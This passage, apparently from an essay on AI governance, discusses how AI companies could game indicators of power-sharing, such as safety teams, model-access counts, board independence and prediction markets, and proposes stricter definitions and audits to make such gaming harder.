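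A company could easily satisfy many of these indicators without sharing control. If it is asked whether it has a safety team, it can keep a team with that name but take away its work. If it reports how many employees may use its best model, it can count people who have a slow or restricted version. It can also appoint an independent director who always agrees with the chief executive. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda note that formal institutions in dictatorships share power only if they can bind the leader, and that many are rubber stamps.

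Prediction markets with little money in them are cheap to manipulate. Accrue listed a contract on Altman's departure that had about $4,000 of liquidity, so a supporter could have made his position look safer by spending a few thousand dollars. The contract that Solflare listed bars people with material non-public information from trading, which may be fair to other traders but excludes the people who know most about who controls the company.

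Careful definitions make indicators harder to game. An access figure should cover only the full model and count people who used it in the past month, and an auditor should check it against the usage logs. Researchers could also keep some items of an index private until they have finished scoring the year, though companies would eventually learn them. They should also record every change in a definition, because a company that redefines "access" just as the number falls may be trying to hide the decline.

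Gaming an indicator does the least damage when a developer can produce the reassuring answer only by giving up some power. Suppose OpenAI added three directors to its foundation's board just to look less concentrated, and none of them sat on the company's board or had business with OpenAI. The votes needed for a majority on the foundation's board would rise from six of eleven to eight of fourteen. The nine directors who now sit on both boards could then outvote the others only if no more than one of the nine dissented, whereas now they can lose up to three.
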